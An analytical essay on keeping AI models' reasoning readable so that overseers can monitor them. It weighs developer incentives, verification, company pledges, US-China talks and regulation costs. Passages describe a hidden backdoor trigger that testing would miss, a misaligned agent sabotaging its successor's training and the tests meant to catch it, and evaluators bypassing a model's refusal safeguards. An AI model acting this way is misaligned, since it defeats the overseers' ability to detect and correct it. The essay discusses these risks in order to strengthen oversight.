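Enough reviewers with good tools could in principle deal with too many alerts, but some researchers think that sufficiently capable systems raise a problem that more staff could not solve. Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that for some decisions no explanation can be both fully accurate and understandable to a person. The fully accurate explanation may be the model's entire calculation, and reading a trillion weights at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. Any shorter explanation omits something that may have mattered.

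This is a strong argument against complete explanation, but people rarely need one. A passenger can learn whether a plane is safe to board without understanding turbulence, and an overseer may need only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether an agent copied itself to another computer. How much the argument matters depends on whether the questions that matter to safety have short, reliable answers, and nobody has shown that they always do.

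The usual reply is that people can check results they could not have found. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. The best examples come from mathematics. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, partly by computer, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales and a team then rewrote it so that a program could check every step, and finished in 2014.

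In some proof-checking systems, a small core program checks every step of a proof, and people can inspect that program closely. If the program and the computer running it are sound, people can rely on a proof without following all of it or trusting whoever wrote it, even if it came from a hostile AI system.

Most of what people want from AI has no such proof. The claim about spheres fits in a sentence, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Nobody can yet write "this model will not deceive its users" precisely enough for a program to check, and a proof of a slightly different statement could be worse than none. In the case study cited earlier, a woman without formal training in software engineering used an agent to build a working healthcare platform she could not have written herself. Engineers could prove that one part of it encrypts records correctly, but the platform's safety for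 patients also depends on how doctors and patients use it.

Without a proof of how a model will behave, people have to test it, and tests can easily miss hidden behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains one particular string of 16 lower-case letters. There are about 4.4 × 10²² possible strings (26¹⁶), so trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 1.4 million years. Examining the model's internals might reveal the trigger sooner, but not reliably.

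AI systems could help people judge work they can't judge alone, for example if one model looks for flaws in another's argument. Researchers have had some success with this method in limited settings, but the comprehension audits paper found no documented case of a frontier developer using it in production. The method also works only if at least one of the models can find the flaws and reports them.

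People can also check a result by waiting to see what happens. This often works for a new drug or a bridge design, but it works badly if the harm is hard to reverse or arrives late. Pistillo and colleagues worry most about a misaligned agent that influences its successor's training and sabotages the tests meant to catch the problem. By the time people saw the results, they might be relying on the successor to review the evidence.

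## Can one company or one country bear the costs alone?

A company that keeps its models readable bears the cost itself, but much of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. If a rival drops readable reasoning and sells a faster or cheaper product, the careful company may lose customers without making anyone much safer. In an example with invented numbers, two developers both end up with unreadable models, even though each would have earned more if both had kept theirs readable.

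### Two developers

Suppose two developers each earn 10 a year, in units of $100 million, while both keep their models' reasoning readable. If only one switches to latent reasoning, it earns 13 and the other earns 6. If both switch, neither has an advantage, and each earns 8 because customers trust both products less. The table shows one developer's earnings.

| | Rival stays readable | Rival switches |
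|---|---|---|
| Developer stays readable | 10 | 6 |
| Developer switches | 13 | 8 |

If the rival stays readable, switching earns 13 and staying earns 10. If the rival switches, switching earns 8 and staying earns 6. Switching earns more either way, and the rival has the same payoffs, so both switch and earn 8 each. They would have earned 10 each if both had stayed readable.

Now suppose switching carries a penalty of 4. If its rival stays readable, a developer gets 9 by switching and 10 by staying readable. If its rival switches, it gets 4 by switching and 6 by staying readable. Each developer therefore does better by staying readable whatever its rival does, and the same is true for any penalty above 3. With a penalty of 2.5, a developer would still switch if its rival stayed readable (10.5 against 10) but not if its rival had already switched (5.5 against 6), so one of the two would probably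 switch.

If the penalty works, nobody has to pay it, but developers must believe they could be caught. If inspectors catch half of those who switch, the fine has to exceed 6. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 30, or $3 billion. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.01 on this scale. A government contract worth 4, open only to developers of readable models, would also make staying readable the better choice.

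### What the example leaves out

These numbers don't include accidents. Suppose latent reasoning adds a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost the developer 40. The expected cost is 4, so a developer that counted it would keep its model readable without any law. Accidents can be expensive for the company responsible. According to a column in Business Day, OpenAI postponed its planned trillion-dollar stock market listing on 8 September, mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face. But much of the harm from an accident falls on other people, and a developer has less reason to count that harm.

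Some customers would also pay more for a model they can check. A hospital or a bank might, while someone who wants a quick answer probably wouldn't. Developers mostly hide the raw reasoning, so customers can't easily tell which model's reasoning is more readable. They would need published scores before they could choose to pay more for the better one.

Real developers also compete for years. Suppose each stays readable only as long as the other does. A developer that switches gains 3 in the first year, then loses 2 in every later year because both then earn 8 instead of 10. After two years of losses, it is worse off than if it had stayed readable. If the rival takes two years to notice, the gain is 6, and the losses take another three years to cancel it.

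Disclosure would shorten that delay. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that most frontier developers value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that its competitors are doing the same. Shared reporting would provide that assurance. The paper concedes that reputational pressure may not be enough, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its lower monitorability scores were bound to attract criticism.

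The threat of retaliation also stops working if a developer believes a short lead would decide the whole contest, because it would then expect no later years in which to lose money. When there are more than two developers, only one has to think this way for the threat to fail. Other developers may be tempted to use recurrent depth. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed it, though this is third-hand and doesn't establish that either has used it.

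The example also assumes that both developers lose when both switch. Latent reasoning might be so efficient that each would earn 12 after both switched. The developers would then have no commercial reason to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, and only the harm to everyone else would justify requiring them to.

### Matching the remedy to the tax

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) argues that the remedy should depend on how large the monitorability tax is compared with the benefit to society. If the tax is small, companies may be able to coordinate through voluntary commitments. If it is larger, a government could require readable reasoning in advanced models or refuse to buy models without it. If the tax is so large that governments fear research will move abroad,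 they may need an international agreement.

Nobody knows which of these cases applies, because no unreadable model has yet clearly outperformed the readable ones. One of the authors later described an informal survey in which technical AI safety researchers' median guess was that latent reasoning would be about ten times as efficient by the time AI matches human abilities, though the answers varied enormously. The author suspected that developers would probably adopt latent reasoning despite any agreement if it was more than about three times as efficient.

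The author had two other doubts. The report concentrated on new architectures, but while the team was finishing it, tests of OpenAI's o3 revealed passages of written reasoning that were already hard to decipher. A ban on latent reasoning would not fix that problem. A temporary agreement could also cause a sudden jump in capability if it collapsed after a few years, because companies that had kept to text might all put huge amounts of computing power into the newly permitted designs at once. The author still thought readable reasoning was probably worth preserving, but less confidently than before.

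Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps they think make sense however large or small the tax is. They want developers to improve their monitorability tests and publish the results, governments to prepare to verify compliance, and outside researchers to look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

### Checking that a rival keeps its word

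Verification has to establish that the models a company declares do reason in readable text, and that it isn't using others it hasn't declared.

For declared models, outside evaluators can read raw chains of thought, test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and confirm its opaque serial depth (the amount of computation it can do between readable points). *Transparency Disclosures* recommends that qualified outsiders also see relevant details of a model's architecture. It quotes Anthropic as saying that it would "generally seek" to share such details with evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that they carry a high risk of accidental leaks. Redwood Research's proposal reduces that risk by relying on interviews and whistleblowers.

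Interviews work best within one country, where the law can protect a whistleblower and punish a company that lies. They are much less useful between hostile governments, because an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret model might go to prison for it.

Finding undeclared models requires tracking the chips that could run them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a compact fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer keeps its data and code, and an inspector reruns randomly chosen stretches of training to check whether they produce the recorded weights. If 2% of the stretches were false and the inspector reran 200, the inspector would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one false stretch (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The inspector also needs a register that tracks chips from the factory onwards, because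 sampling would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

This approach is still far from a working inspection system. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design for parties that barely trust each other, and describes a field that has too few people and lacks a shared plan.

Compute records also can't show whether a model's reasoning is readable, because a looped model and an ordinary one can use the same amount of computing power. An agreement on readable reasoning would need a check of the model's design, which is the information companies most want to protect. One option is to rerun part of the training on a machine that both governments trust and that reports only whether the model's depth is within the limit. Somebody would have to build that machine and convince both governments that it reveals nothing else.

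### What companies have promised

Competition can weaken a costly promise, as Anthropic's policy on pausing development shows. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had revised the policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the example's terms, Anthropic was no longer willing to be the developer that earns 6. Under SB 53, the company can revise its own policy again as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

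In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. The essay isn't binding, and the second and third steps depend on people outside Anthropic.

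Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities, check whether the systems follow human intentions, and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no fine. It doesn't commit the companies to keeping their systems' reasoning readable.

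Since October, most of the visible activity has been about the terms on which evaluators will work. Anthropic has promised them access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff. Its first choice is Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they review.

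Evaluators and companies have also argued over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It now says that evaluators it has worked with before can decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says that it wants only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may say when it has made major redactions.

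One proposal in those talks would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make the evaluators less useful for coordination. A company deciding whether to keep up costly safety measures needs to know how its rivals compare, and evaluators who have seen only one company can't provide that information.

Employees' freedom to talk to outsiders is also in dispute. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Both had helped write the 2025 position paper on readable reasoning. OpenAI rejects their account and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors.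 Whoever is right, a verification scheme built on interviews will produce little if employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid.

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing was still taking place inside the companies by mid-November. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results in one setting often don't carry over to another, so more outside testing would be of limited help.

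Some companies have also held back even though no rival had agreed to do the same. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. These decisions fit the two-developer example only if the companies expected carelessness to hurt them more than delay. Nobody else can count on such voluntary restraint, because each company decides for itself when to stop.

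### The United States and China

A federal law could put every American developer under the same rule, but it would not bind developers in China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries' presidents agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for AI safety.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to carry warnings about incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, but not to produce joint rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. Congress has not passed a law requiring this, so American officials might have nothing to pass on unless companies reported incidents voluntarily.

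Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The principle is welcome, but an officer who spends only twenty seconds approving a target would satisfy it. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

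On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI or hold it back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. None of the reported agreements mentions readable reasoning. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

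A verified agreement would go much further than an incident channel. War on the Rocks sets out one possible version, in which both countries would declare large training runs in advance. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. If the two didn't match, the secretariat could ask for supervised access.

Even narrow records can reveal more than they are meant to. A series of reports on computing use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures could indicate how reliable a country's data centres are. Each side would also have to consider what the other might infer from stored records a few years later, using better AI. The article proposes letting the inspected country check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but describes this as unproven against a determined state.

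Some monitoring could still suit both governments if each expects the other to keep advancing and wants to avoid a surprise. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring, since a warning would mainly help the country behind. Business Day's columnist is more hopeful, because neither government would benefit from an AI system that nobody can control. They do share that interest, but it doesn't determine how much each would reveal to the other.

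### How long a lead lasts

Without an agreement, a leading developer can delay only until its rivals catch up. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long that would take, because anyone can test them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

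A single six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead or a quarter of a six-month one. A lasting tax matters more. The table assumes that the follower faces no such tax and otherwise advances as quickly as the leader.

| How much readable reasoning slows the leader | Lead lost each year | A three-month lead lasts | A six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
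| 25% | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 6 months | 1 year |

At the low end of the tax, a leader could keep its models readable for years without an agreement while it looked for a replacement for readable reasoning. At the high end, it would have to choose within about a year. These figures are only as reliable as DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag. The leaders may also have stronger models that they use only internally, which would make the true lead longer. But a follower that learns from the leader's products could catch up faster than the table assumes.

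An American company worries more about losing ground to American rivals than to Chinese open-weight models. While Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer describes GPT-5.5 as about as capable of carrying out cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, or slightly less. OpenAI relied on refusals and vetting to prevent misuse. AISI found a way around those safeguards in six hours. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version.

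A leading AI developer's closest rivals are often in the same country, where one law could cover them all. A national rule would remove the pressure from a domestic competitor a few weeks behind and leave only the pressure from a foreign one several months behind. If safety measures put developers at only a moderate disadvantage, that is a good reason to start with domestic law rather than wait for a treaty.

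### The case against paying

Opponents of such a law can argue that a ban would raise prices and electricity use if looped models do the same work with less computing power. Business Day's columnist, who wants governments to step in, expects developers to argue that such designs reduce the need for unpopular data centres.

There is also evidence that regulation can slow innovation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour rules that become much stricter once a firm has 50 employees. Firms just below that size were less likely to innovate, and the economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. The loss was in incremental rather than radical improvements. SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue could discourage growth in the same way, but few companies would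 turn away sales to avoid compliance costs of less than 1% of revenue.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is a harsher precedent. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Such a law can also benefit large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg reported in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors in the law's first week. The websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, which made the vendor market 17% more concentrated.

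A duty to prove that a model is readable could also favour incumbents, because OpenAI can afford a department for it and a start-up can't. But the GDPR applies to firms of every size, while the American frontier laws place most of their duties on large developers. The evidence is a better argument for keeping smaller developers exempt from those duties than for having no rules.

Vague rules can raise companies' costs. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of medical device to American regulators waited about seven months longer for approval than the second company did. Novel technology didn't explain much of the difference, but approval was considerably faster once regulators had published objective guidelines. A law on readable reasoning that set a limit on depth, or specified the tests a model must pass, would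 probably cost developers less than one that required models to be "sufficiently monitorable".

The fear that rivals won't adopt a measure is strongest when skipping it would save them a lot of money, but skipping many of these measures would save almost nothing. A developer that already calculates monitorability scores for its own use can publish them at little extra cost, and it can report a model's depth relative to an open-weight model without revealing the design. Longer reasoning costs more, but OpenAI found that it makes models easier to monitor. It often improves their answers too, so part of the extra spending goes toward a better product.

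Monitoring can also pay for itself. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year running agents and another $20 million monitoring them. If monitoring prevents one $50 million incident every two years, it saves an average of $25 million a year. A company can justify that spending even if its competitors don't monitor their agents. But the case depends on how often serious incidents would happen without monitoring, and no company has published a reliable figure.

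Acting alone is harder on architecture, because a rival could use an unreadable design and keep the whole saving. A developer that shelves such a design today cannot reliably find out whether its competitors have done the same.
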